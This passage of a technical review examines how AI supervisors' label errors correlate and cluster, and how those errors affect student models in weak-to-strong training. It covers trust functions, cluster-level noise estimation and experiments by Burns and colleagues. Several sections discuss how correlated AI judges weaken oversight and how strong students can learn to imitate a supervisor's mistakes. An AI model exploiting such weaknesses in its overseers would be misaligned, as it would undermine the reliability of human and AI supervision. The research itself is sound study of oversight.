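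Baldock and colleagues measured an input's difficulty using the trained network's internal representations. At each layer, they found the 30 training examples whose representations were most similar to the input's and took a majority vote of their classes. The prediction depth is the first layer at which the vote matches the network's final prediction and keeps matching it in every later layer. For a new input, this calculation doesn't use the correct label, so testing whether the network errs more often at greater depths is not circular.

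Across four image datasets, with 250 copies of a smaller ResNet on each, accuracy fell as prediction depth (the layer at which a network settles on its answer) rose. An image's prediction depth in one network also indicated how much 24 other networks would agree about it. However, some images with low prediction depth repeatedly received the same wrong class. The network settles on these errors early, as it does on its easiest correct answers.

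### Errors that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. The answers came from two public leaderboards that both use questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
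|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The agreement rate for models from the same company was about two percentage points higher on HELM and seven points higher on Hugging Face.

The chance rates assume that a model with no knowledge picks evenly among the wrong options. Some models favour particular answer letters, and two models that each put 75% of their wrong answers on the same letter would agree about 60% of the time without sharing any belief about the question. This could explain some agreement between weak models but is less likely to explain agreement between accurate ones. Mistakes in the answer key are a bigger concern for accurate models, because two models that both give the right answer would be counted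 as sharing an error.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) corrects for models' preference for certain answer letters by comparing their agreement with the agreement expected after reshuffling each model's own wrong answers. It finds signs of shared errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, but the sample is small, and one comparison, with only 12 shared wrong answers, was not statistically significant. In a larger test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

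Models can also err on the same inputs without sharing a misconception. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency,

k = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀),

where c is the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c₀ is the share one would expect if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two supervisors both have the error rates of the two-region example, 5% on easy inputs and 65% on hard ones, and err independently within each region. Then c is 0.833 and c₀ is 0.718, which gives k = 0.41. When the two error rates are equal, as here, k is also the ordinary correlation between the errors.

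That much correlation removes most of the benefit of adding supervisors. If every pair among m votes has an error correlation of ρ, the votes are equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent votes. With ρ = 0.41, 32 supervisors are equivalent to 2.3 independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 language models were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes on three language-inference tasks. Shared difficulty alone could produce a figure close to this. Some of the errors may also be matters of opinion, because people disagree about many of these items and the calculation counts any departure from one official label as an error.

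Shared difficulty and shared misconceptions both violate the class-conditional assumption, but misconceptions are more likely to cause lasting harm to a student model, because the errors they cause concentrate on one particular wrong label.

Goel and colleagues refined error consistency to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probabilities a model gives each answer. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also trained strong students on weak supervisors' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. This would make sense if students can correct fewer of the errors they share with their supervisors, but the tasks may also differ in other ways.

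More recent studies find shared errors outside multiple-choice tests. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimate the rough size of unfamiliar quantities. Within a run, a model's repeated answers to a question vary almost independently around an average, which is wrong by an amount specific to that question. Averaging repeated answers reduces the effect of this variation but leaves the question-specific error. That error correlates between models at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values.

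Models from the same family were not clearly more alike in that study. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly finds that language-model judges from different providers share errors about as much as judges from the same provider. Using supervisors from several companies may therefore do little to make their errors independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three commercial models on 568 questions, and compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research. This result is harder to interpret, because even two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance make perfectly correlated errors, since their errors depend only on the outcomes. A fair comparison would need people's forecasts on the same questions.

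### Predicting whether a weak label is right

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's errors are predictable. They ran a supervisor on questions with known answers and saved its hidden state, the numbers its last layer computes, at the end of each answer. They then trained a small network, which they call a trust function, to predict from these numbers whether the answer was right. On new questions, the trust function scores each weak label between 0 and 1.

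The AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate right labels from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With supervisors of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, the reported AUC was 0.92 on world knowledge, 0.83 and 0.84 on two sets of mathematics problems, and 0.91 on chess.

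In a multiple-choice test, the class is the letter of the right answer. The letters are arbitrary, so questions with the answer A should be no harder than questions with the answer C. Unless the supervisor favoured some letters, its error rate should be the same for every class. If its errors were also random within each class, a model that predicted them from the question alone would have an AUC of about 0.5.

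However, the trust function also takes the supervisor's label as input, which makes its AUC weaker evidence against random errors. If the supervisor's hidden state contains traces of the right answer, the trust function could detect even random errors by comparing those traces with the label.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on chess with a version that used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the supervisor had written a move. Its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.96 at the end of the answer, so the position alone partly predicts whether the move will be wrong. Some of this could still come from differences between classes, because the class of a chess puzzle is its correct move and some moves are easier to find than others.

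The world-knowledge figure is probably inflated. It is an average over five benchmarks, and for the 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor the AUC was almost exactly 1 on three of them (OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC), but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the function on about 100,000 MMLU questions. The MMLU exams contain only about 16,000, so the researchers probably used the auxiliary training set distributed with the benchmark, which includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If so, the function's training data included the questions on which it scored almost perfectly.

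This would also explain the odd result that functions trained and tested on separate questions from the same benchmark had a lower average AUC (0.82) than the function from MMLU (0.92). Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference to MMLU's larger training set. The results on SciQ and SocialIQA are probably the better guide to how well the function transfers to new questions of the same type. Such functions do not transfer to a different type of task, since one trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on world knowledge.

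The mathematics results connect the errors to an independent measure of difficulty. A 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor answered the OMNI-MATH problems, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the 416 answers that its trust function scored highest:

| Difficulty level | Problems | Answers kept | Share of kept answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 67% |
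| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% |

The function kept 71% of the answers at the easiest level and under 2% at the hardest. Even among the answers it kept, errors were far more common on the harder problems, although the last two rows are based on few answers. In chess, the puzzles it kept had lower ratings than a random sample.

### What filtering by trust achieved

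Training the student only on the most trusted labels improved its performance in most comparisons, but the gains varied widely. Each row below compares students trained on equal numbers of examples. AIME is a mathematics competition and MATH is a set of mathematics problems.

| Supervisor and student | Task | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 14B | Chess | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
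| OLMo2 1B, OLMo2 13B | Chess | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B | AIME | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

On SciQ and SocialIQA, where overlap with the training questions is less of a concern, filtering improved all eight students by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe their method as "near-lossless", meaning that students do about as well as with clean labels. That description fits the Llama result but not the larger OLMo2 students, which still did much worse on chess than with clean labels.

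In the first row, trusted labels did better than clean ones, partly because the answer key accepts only one move. When the function trusted a move that the key counted as wrong, the move led to a winning mate 66% of the time. Replacing these moves with the ones in the key reduced the student's accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Easier puzzles alone do not explain this advantage, since a student trained on random puzzles with the same spread of ratings reached 35.9% accuracy.

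### Errors that difficulty does not explain

Models also make mistakes on easy inputs. In the OMNI-MATH test, 20% of the trusted answers to the easiest problems were wrong. The images that received the same wrong class at a shallow prediction depth are another example, since the network processed them as if they were easy. A difficulty score would miss both groups.

Different models fail on different questions. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. But a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because on some questions enough models were wrong together to outvote the ones that were right.

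Other evidence shows errors with a structure that a transition matrix can represent. In *The Value of Being Wrong*, Zhao and Yu (2026) recorded the true class and the wrong prediction for each error that a vision-language model made on fine-grained image classification. On new images, 94.2% of the model's errors repeated a pair it had already produced, such as calling a song sparrow a fox sparrow. This supports Patrini and colleagues' expectation that class-level noise models suit fine-grained classes.

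The percentage overstates the regularity, because the model had misclassified 4,881 of the 5,994 labelled bird images, so nearly all the common confusions were already recorded. Repeated pairs also do not show that errors are random within a class. If the model mistakes mainly young or blurred song sparrows for fox sparrows, the pair recurs even though the errors depend on the picture. For open-ended questions about images, only 3.0% of the errors repeated an earlier pair exactly, partly because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

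Confident errors are a practical problem because the supervisor's confidence does not reveal them. For the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models on the 46 science questions, GPT-4.1's average confidence ranged from 0.84 to 0.93, and the Claude models' ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. Such errors can also harm training. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the Llama student on the MATH answers Gemma was most confident about, it scored 41.3%, compared with 43.0% after training on unfiltered weak labels and 45.8% before any training.

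## How language-model annotators' reliability varies within a class

Another way to find predictable errors is to group similar inputs and measure how often the annotator is right in each group. Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang did this in *Where LLM Annotators Fail* with labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo on five graphs, each a collection of linked documents. The annotator read a document's text and chose its subject from a list.

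On DBLP, a collection of research papers in four classes, the annotator labelled 64.7% of the "Database" papers correctly. Its accuracy was 81.0% in one cluster of these papers and 21.6% in another.

In the second cluster, the three wrong classes share the other 78.4% of the labels, so at least one of them is more common than the right label. This is enough to mislead a student that recognises these papers as a group.

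To form the clusters, the researchers used a network that had learned, without labels, to represent each document and its links as a list of numbers. They then divided each graph into twice as many clusters as it has classes. They measured accuracy for every combination of cluster and class that contained at least 20 documents.

| Dataset | Average accuracy per class | Average gap between best and worst cluster | F statistic |
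|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 65% | 71 points | 25.8 |
| Cora | 59% | 55 points | 14.8 |
| PubMed | 76% | 14 points | 25.7 |
| WikiCS | 68% | 65 points | 34.2 |
| DBLP | 71% | 62 points | 125.3 |

The F statistic compares the variation between clusters with the variation that sampling alone would produce. It should be about 1 if errors are random within a class, and the test rejects that hypothesis on all five datasets. The gap between the best and worst clusters is a rougher guide, because small clusters can differ widely by chance. An accuracy of 65% measured on 20 documents, for example, has a standard error of almost 11 points. PubMed's F statistic is large even though accuracy varies little between its clusters, because the dataset contains almost 20,000 papers.

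To check the procedure, Thapaliya and colleagues applied it to another graph, with artificial labels drawn from a single confusion matrix. The F statistic was 1.1 (p = 0.19), so the clustering did not create the variation. They also point out that other clustering methods changed their final model's accuracy by at most 0.8 points, but this is weaker evidence because the cluster-level estimates contribute only about half a point to that accuracy.

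Some of the variation could come from the clean labels. The study describes DBLP as a publication-venue graph. If a paper's official class depends on where it appeared, an annotator that classifies by content would be marked wrong on a database-conference paper about another subject.

The researchers repeated the training experiments with labels from GPT-5.4 mini for the same documents. The newer model was more accurate on WikiCS (74% versus 67%) and DBLP (77% versus 69%), but no better on the other three datasets. The researchers report that it still erred unevenly across clusters of the same class on CiteSeer and WikiCS. But the figures they give for it are the accuracies of student models trained on its labels, so this replicates the variation within classes only indirectly.

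### Why a confusion matrix cannot show the variation

A confusion matrix contains only class averages, and different patterns of error can produce the same average. If the "Database" class consisted only of the two clusters above, with 73% of the papers in the easier one, its diagonal entry would be 0.65. An annotator that was right on 65% of the papers in each cluster would have the same entry.

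This limits what comparing matrices can establish. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five sets of labels for SemEval, a dataset for naming the relation between two nouns in a sentence, such as cause and effect. One set came from Llama 3 70B, which was wrong about half the time. Three had artificial noise that made 50% of the labels wrong, and the fifth came from a majority vote of 164 hand-written rules.

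Accuracy varied more across classes for the language model's labels than for labels with artificial noise. The model tended to confuse related classes, and the matrices for different language models looked alike. Ye and colleagues conclude that this noise is more "context-dependent" than artificial noise. Their observations rule out a constant flip rate, but class-conditional noise with unequal rows would produce all of them.

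The SiDyP paper also trained BERT, a small language model, on each set of labels. Its own method, SiDyP, looks up likely alternatives to a doubtful label among similar texts and then refines the choice.

| Source of wrong labels (about 50% wrong) | Accuracy of ordinary training | Accuracy with SiDyP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.6% | 64.3% |
| Artificial, spread evenly over the other classes | 65.1% | 74.3% |
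| Artificial, all moved to one other class | 41.0% | 59.6% |
| Artificial, input-dependent | 59.8% | 73.2% |

The language model's errors did more harm than the artificial input-dependent errors. But the most harmful noise was class-conditional and gave all the mislabeled examples in a class the same wrong label. The low score with Llama's labels could therefore come from confusion between related classes, even if reliability did not vary within a class.

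Finding variation within a class requires looking at the inputs behind each entry in the confusion matrix. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) use the matrix to find classes with many errors, then read five to ten of the affected documents. In one of their cases, Llama 3.3 70B found only 46% of the government attacks on civilians in news reports from Pakistan. Reading documents from two such projects revealed gaps and conflicts in the written coding rules, and revising the rules reduced errors on new documents. These errors depend on the input because they are concentrated in documents whose correct label is unclear under the rules, but revising the rules is a more direct remedy than modeling the noise.

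### Judges that fail on particular answers

Language models also judge whether answers are right or wrong, and a student can learn from those verdicts as weak labels. The two true classes are right answers and wrong answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

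The judges accepted correct answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones. The researchers found this mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often annotators rejected wrong answers, but it mattered a great deal which model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B and only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3 32B. Zhou and colleagues compared only problems on which every model gave at least one wrong answer, so the gap isn't simply due to the models failing on different problems. Weak models tended to make visible slips such as contradicting themselves, while strong models carried an early mistake through an otherwise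 consistent argument. A student trained on these verdicts would probably learn to accept most of Qwen3's wrong answers.

*HALLMARK* (2026) shows a similar contrast in models that check citations. Three models detected between 66% and 73% of the false references that a language model generated, but at least 92% of those in an adversarial set. The lower figures are based on 90 references, after the researchers removed 23 that turned out to be real papers.

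These differences can make class-level correction worse than no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies a common use of judges, which is to estimate the share of a model's answers that are right. Let a be the share of right answers the judge rejects and b the share of wrong answers it accepts. The usual correction is

(share accepted − b) / (1 − a − b),

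the formula from the second section, applied here to a total instead of a single input. The denominator measures the judge's quality: it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

On biology questions, Mistral Large's quality as a judge was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
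|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |

Using shared rates made the error much larger and gave 95% intervals that excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion looked certain. Using separate rates removed this false certainty, but the intervals were about 100 points wide because the formula divides by a number close to zero for Gemma. Fiedler chose biology as a severe case. In mathematics, the judges' quality differed less between the two models, but using shared rates still made a near tie look like a deficit of six to nine points.

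Totals corrected with class-level error rates can also be wrong when the mix of inputs changes, because those rates depend on how often each kind of input occurs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows this dependence for estimates of how often people see prohibited posts. Suppose the supervisor from the two-region example labels posts, and the hard 20% of posts receive 40% of the views. Its error rate is 17% per post but 29% per view, so correcting a count of views with the 17% rate would give the wrong total.

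### Groups with similar error rates

Error rates do not always differ much between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compares a language model's labels with those of individual human raters, grouped by characteristics such as ethnicity. None of its 21 tests found a significant difference in error rates after correction for multiple testing. The largest gap was on one dataset, where the model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black raters and 23% to 30% of those from other groups. These groups consist of people who disagree about the right answer, not of different kinds of input, so the result has little bearing on whether errors concentrate on certain inputs.

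When an annotator makes very few errors, it is hard to measure how its reliability varies. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a language model classified uses of the English verb "consider", and its error rate ranged from 0% to about 2% across types of text such as magazines and academic prose. But it made only 14 errors on one of its two tasks and 12 on the other, and the highest rate came from a single error among 48 examples. These errors are too few to show whether they cluster, and they would do little harm to a student model unless they all fell on one narrow group of examples.

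### Estimating reliability without clean labels

The clusters in DBLP suggest replacing one error rate per class with one per class and cluster. Thapaliya and colleagues estimate these rates without clean labels in a method they call Cluster-Aware Noise Estimation, or CANE. The student is a graph neural network, which classifies a document using both its own features and those of the documents linked to it. The method works as follows:

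1. Select typical documents from every cluster, 50 times as many as there are classes, and ask the language model to label them. Label 40% of them first, as a probe.
2. For each document in the probe, calculate the share of its neighbours that have the same weak label. Its neighbours are labelled documents that are linked to it or have similar features.
3. Average these shares over all probe documents with the same cluster and the same weak label. The result is a reliability score R between 0 and 1. If a combination has too few documents, use the average for the cluster or for the whole graph.
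4. Train the student on the weak labels and let it label more documents. Accept a new label only if the student's confidence exceeds a base threshold for the class plus α(1 − R), where α is typically 0.3.
5. Retrain the student. If it disagrees with an existing label, change that label only if the share of labelled neighbours that support the change exceeds 0.5 + 0.5R. Repeat until the labels stop changing, then train the final student.

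Suppose the base threshold for a class is 0.55. In a cluster with R = 0.8, the student needs a confidence of 0.61 to add a label and the support of 90% of the neighbours to change one. In a cluster with R = 0.2, it needs a confidence of 0.79 to add a label but only 60% support to change one. The method therefore adds labels more cautiously and changes them more readily where the annotator seems unreliable.

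R contains much less information than a transition matrix for each cluster. It does not record which wrong labels are common, so it cannot show whether a particular wrong label outnumbers the right one. It also groups documents by their weak label instead of their true class, which is unknown.

R is not necessarily close to the annotator's accuracy either. On PubMed, Thapaliya and colleagues report that their estimate recovers the annotator's accuracy of 88%, but that the average score among combinations with enough data is only 0.575. The scores may be more useful for ranking clusters than for estimating how many labels are wrong.

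### How much the cluster-level estimates help

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the annotator, students trained with CANE averaged 76.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for LoCLE, the strongest competing method, which refines labels without an explicit noise model. CANE did better in eight of the ten combinations of dataset and network type, and again in eight of ten with labels from GPT-5.4 mini.

Most of this advantage does not come from the reliability scores. The researchers removed or replaced parts of the method to measure what each contributes:

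| Change to the method | Effect on average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the reliability scores | Falls by 0.49 points |
| Use one score per class instead of one per class and cluster | Loses 0.45 of those 0.49 points |
| Calculate the scores from clean labels | Almost none |
| At step 4, replace R with the variance of the student's confidence in each cluster | 0.2 points, within random variation |

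The scores lose almost all their benefit when they no longer vary within a class, as one would expect if local differences in reliability matter. But the benefit is only half a point, and accuracy varied more than that between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in the last comparison. Most of the benefit came from one of the two network types. By comparison, removing an unrelated term from the training loss raised accuracy on WikiCS by about three points.

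Scores from clean labels did no better, so more accurate estimates would not help this method much. The method may be limited because it uses the scores only to raise or lower thresholds. At step 4, a statistic with no model of the annotator's errors worked as well, which suggests that the threshold needs to vary between clusters but that exactly why it varies matters little.

Of the 4,787 label changes in step 5 across all runs, 57% replaced a wrong label with the right one, 23% replaced a right label with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong label with another.

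Thapaliya and colleagues also tried forward correction with a single matrix, the average of their estimates over the clusters. This lowered average accuracy across the five datasets by 1.9 points. They think the matrix corrected too little in the hardest clusters, where it overstates the annotator's accuracy. The matrix may also have been inaccurate even as an average. It was estimated from agreement between neighbours and spread all errors evenly over the wrong classes, and on PubMed it would probably have overstated the noise. The experiment is therefore not a clean test of forward correction with a well-measured class-level matrix. Forward correction could also use a different matrix for each cluster.

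### Sparse data and shared mistakes

CANE failed most clearly on Cora, the smallest graph. With one network type, it reached 75.0% accuracy and LoCLE reached 79.8%. The gap grew to about six points with labels from GPT-5.4 mini. With the other network type, CANE was slightly more accurate than LoCLE with both annotators' labels.

The researchers give two explanations for the deficit. First, LoCLE also changes the links in the graph, which works well on small graphs whose linked documents usually share a class. Second, Cora's 14 clusters and 7 classes make 98 combinations, but the probe contains only 140 documents, so more than a quarter of the combinations had too few documents for a score of their own.

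Having more classes makes this problem worse. On ogbn-arxiv, a graph with 40 classes, 97% of the combinations lacked enough data, and quadrupling the number of labels reduced that share only to 94%. Using a separate error table for each cluster also loses much of the simplicity that makes a class-level model attractive.

More labels would not correct shared mistakes. In one Cora cluster, 96% of the papers belong to the same class, and the annotator mislabelled all of them. Neighbouring papers almost all had the same wrong label, so the cluster received a high reliability score, R. When R is close to 1, step 5 changes a document's label only if nearly all of its labelled neighbours support the change, so the high score kept the errors from being corrected.

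Agreement was still informative on average. On CiteSeer, 79% of the neighbours of a correctly labelled document had the same label, compared with 25% for a mislabelled one. On DBLP, where accuracy varied most clearly between clusters, the figures were much closer, at 55% and 41%.

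## Experiments with equal error rates and different error patterns

Real supervisors that err in different patterns usually also err at different rates, so it is hard to tell which difference affects the student. In a controlled experiment, researchers start from clean labels, make the same number wrong in each version, and vary only which inputs get the wrong labels. They train the same student on each version and test it on clean labels.

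If 900 of the 10,000 negative reviews are mislabeled, those 900 could be chosen at random or all be sarcastic. Class-level correction is the same in both cases, so if the resulting students differ in accuracy, the confusion matrix is missing information that affects training.

### Errors that a student can simulate

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. In one, they controlled which errors the student could reproduce. They passed the SciQ science questions through a mid-sized language model and kept the list of numbers it computed for each question. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k numbers. A student that used more of the list could always reproduce the supervisor by giving the extra numbers no weight. The supervisors learned from 10,000 clean examples and labelled another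 13,000 for the students.

Students trained on these labels were barely more accurate than their supervisors. The students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its errors. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these became much more accurate than their labels. Finally, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student roughly matched the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, which means that it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Li and Cai's formula describes the same split between filtered and inherited error.

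Another experiment kept every individual error the same and changed only how easy the errors were to copy. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt stating the supervisor's verdict and asking the student what it thought. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered,

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the same student trained on clean labels. Without the added sentence, the students recovered about 20% of the gap. With it, they recovered 0.2%. The researchers also tried a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions even when they contradict the weak label. The sentence reduced the recovery with that loss from about 80% to 4.6% on average, although several tasks did better.

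The supervisor and its confusion matrix are identical in both versions of the task, so no transition matrix could predict the difference, which depends on what the student can detect in the input.

### Five artificial patterns and one real one

Burns and colleagues also compared the labels of a real weak model with five artificial sets of the same accuracy. To make each artificial set, they flipped the clean labels of:

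- random inputs
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the inputs about which a strong model trained on clean labels was least sure
- the inputs on which that strong model was right and most confident.

The share of the gap that students recovered varied widely between the label sets. Students trained with random flips often kept improving throughout training, while those trained with flips on the longest prompts soon began to copy the errors. With the real weak model's labels, students often improved at first and then started to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

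The deciding condition from the second section explains why random flips differ from errors on long prompts. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the right label is still in the majority in any large group of similar inputs. If the wrong labels are those on the longest 30% of prompts, every label on a long prompt is wrong, and a language model can easily detect length. When long prompts are equally common in both classes, the two sets of labels have the same transition matrix. Both classes have the same error rate in that matrix, so using it for correction would change no decisions.

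The last two patterns differ in how much they can reduce the student's accuracy. Suppose a student trained on clean labels would get 60% of the uncertain inputs right and nearly all of the confident ones. A student that learned every flipped label instead would lose 60 points of accuracy on the uncertain inputs and almost 100 on the confident ones.

### Imitation over training and across student sizes

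The early gain followed by imitation also appeared in the main experiments, on 22 language tasks. Stopping training when accuracy on clean labels peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked. Stopping at peak clean-label accuracy requires clean labels, so it can be used to measure the loss from imitation but is not a remedy.

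In another task, students predicted which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Students much larger than their supervisors often reached peak accuracy well before they had seen all the training data once, so they could not have memorised individual wrong labels by repetition. They must have learned a pattern in the errors that carried over to new inputs.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit those errors and the same training objective. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

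They warn that this may not last. Their students had no special training in predicting what a smaller model would say, but future models trained on human text may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say. The experiment with the verdict in the prompt was an extreme version of this, and almost all the benefit of a stronger student disappeared.

The trend with size is also weaker evidence than it looks. The language tasks have two classes, so agreeing with a wrong label is the same as being wrong. A larger student would make fewer mistakes on the mislabeled inputs even if no student copied anything. Measuring copying would require comparing each student, on the same inputs, with a student of equal size trained on clean labels.

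In chess, larger students again agreed with the supervisor less, yet for a given supervisor they recovered a smaller share of the gap. Disagreeing with the supervisor is not enough, because a student can reject the supervisor's wrong move and still choose another wrong one. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model did without any training on puzzles.

A student that gives wrong answers may still have learned something useful. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers fine-tuned models on weak labels, then fitted a linear classifier to their internal features using clean labels. The classifier reached 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for features from the original models and 82% for full fine-tuning on clean labels. Training on flawed labels had made it easier to tell correct from incorrect answers using the features.

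### Training only on easy inputs

If a supervisor is reliable only on easy inputs, one option is to discard its labels on hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested the best case, in which every remaining label is correct. They trained models on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300 and tested them on puzzles of all ratings.

Training on easy puzzles improved average accuracy over the untrained model, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, the models did about the same as before training or slightly worse. The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty because they reflect how people do on the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first move.

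Language tasks gave a more favourable result. The researchers rated each example's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. With clean labels and a fixed number of training examples, accuracy generally rose when they allowed harder examples into the training set, but large models trained on easy examples often did well. In preliminary tests with difficulty ratings from GPT-4, models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of examples also generalised well. Those ratings may be noisy, so the "easy" examples may have included some hard ones.

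When labels on hard inputs are wrong, the student therefore learns something false and also lacks correct labels it could have learned from. Filtering prevents only the first problem. In the same study, keeping only the supervisor's most confident 5% to 20% of weak labels helped when about 60% of all labels were right, but stopped helping when around 70% to 80% were right.

### Matched error rates on graphs

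*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* uses the same design on ten graphs of linked items such as papers, books and web pages. GPT-4o-mini labeled the items, and the researchers then created five artificial sets of labels with the same error rate for each graph.

In two of the artificial sets, the errors depend only on the item's class. One set spreads them evenly over the other classes, and the other assigns them all to the next class on the list. In the remaining three, errors are more likely on particular items: those whose neighbours belong to other classes, those with features unlike the rest of their class, and those that a trained network classifies with low confidence. The student is GraphSAGE, a graph neural network.

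| Source of wrong labels | Average of ten graphs | Cora-ML (31% wrong) | History (32% wrong) | Children (58% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 87.0% | 83.2% | 49.6% |
| Artificial, input-dependent (three types) | 68.7–70.6% | 76.7–80.2% | 81.5–82.4% | 46.4–47.9% |
| Artificial, spread evenly | 69.0% | 73.6% | 82.4% | 47.9% |
| Artificial, all moved to the next class | 61.8% | 66.5% | 78.8% | 12.0% |
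| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 70.3% | 66.5% | 39.2% |

Making errors depend on the input did little extra harm by itself. The three artificial error types mislabel items at random, with some items more likely to be picked than others, so the right label can remain the most common one among similar items. On Children, a graph of books in 24 classes, a 58% error rate lowered accuracy by less than two points when the errors were spread evenly across classes. When all the errors went to the next class instead, that wrong label became more common than the right one, and accuracy collapsed.

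GPT-4o-mini's errors did the most damage on seven of the ten graphs. About 68% of its labels on History were right, and the student trained on them scored 66.5%, so it filtered out almost none of the errors. A network trained to recognise mislabelled History items from their features alone had an AUC of 0.86, so the errors were also predictable, although some of that predictability may come from differences in error rates between classes.

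The experiment does not isolate the effect of variation within classes, because GPT-4o-mini's errors also concentrate on a few wrong classes, and accuracy was lower where that concentration was greater. A transition matrix can represent both that concentration and unequal error rates between classes. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, the model put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East", while the official category was "World".

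The benchmark also tests class-level correction directly. With GPT-4o-mini's labels, a standard graph network averaged 51.6% accuracy without correction and 44.1% with forward correction, which lowered accuracy on eight of the ten graphs. The largest loss, from 61.3% to 30.3%, was on a graph with 44 classes, whose matrix has 1,892 free entries. Poor estimates of the matrix could explain much of that loss. Another method learns a class-level matrix as an extra layer of the network. It averaged 52.6% and raised accuracy on one graph from 59.4% to 64.3%, so class-level correction can help with a language model's errors.

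These results are weaker evidence about strong students. A small graph network is no better than GPT-4o-mini at reading text, so it has little independent information for rejecting a plausible wrong label.

### Medical images and misleading backgrounds

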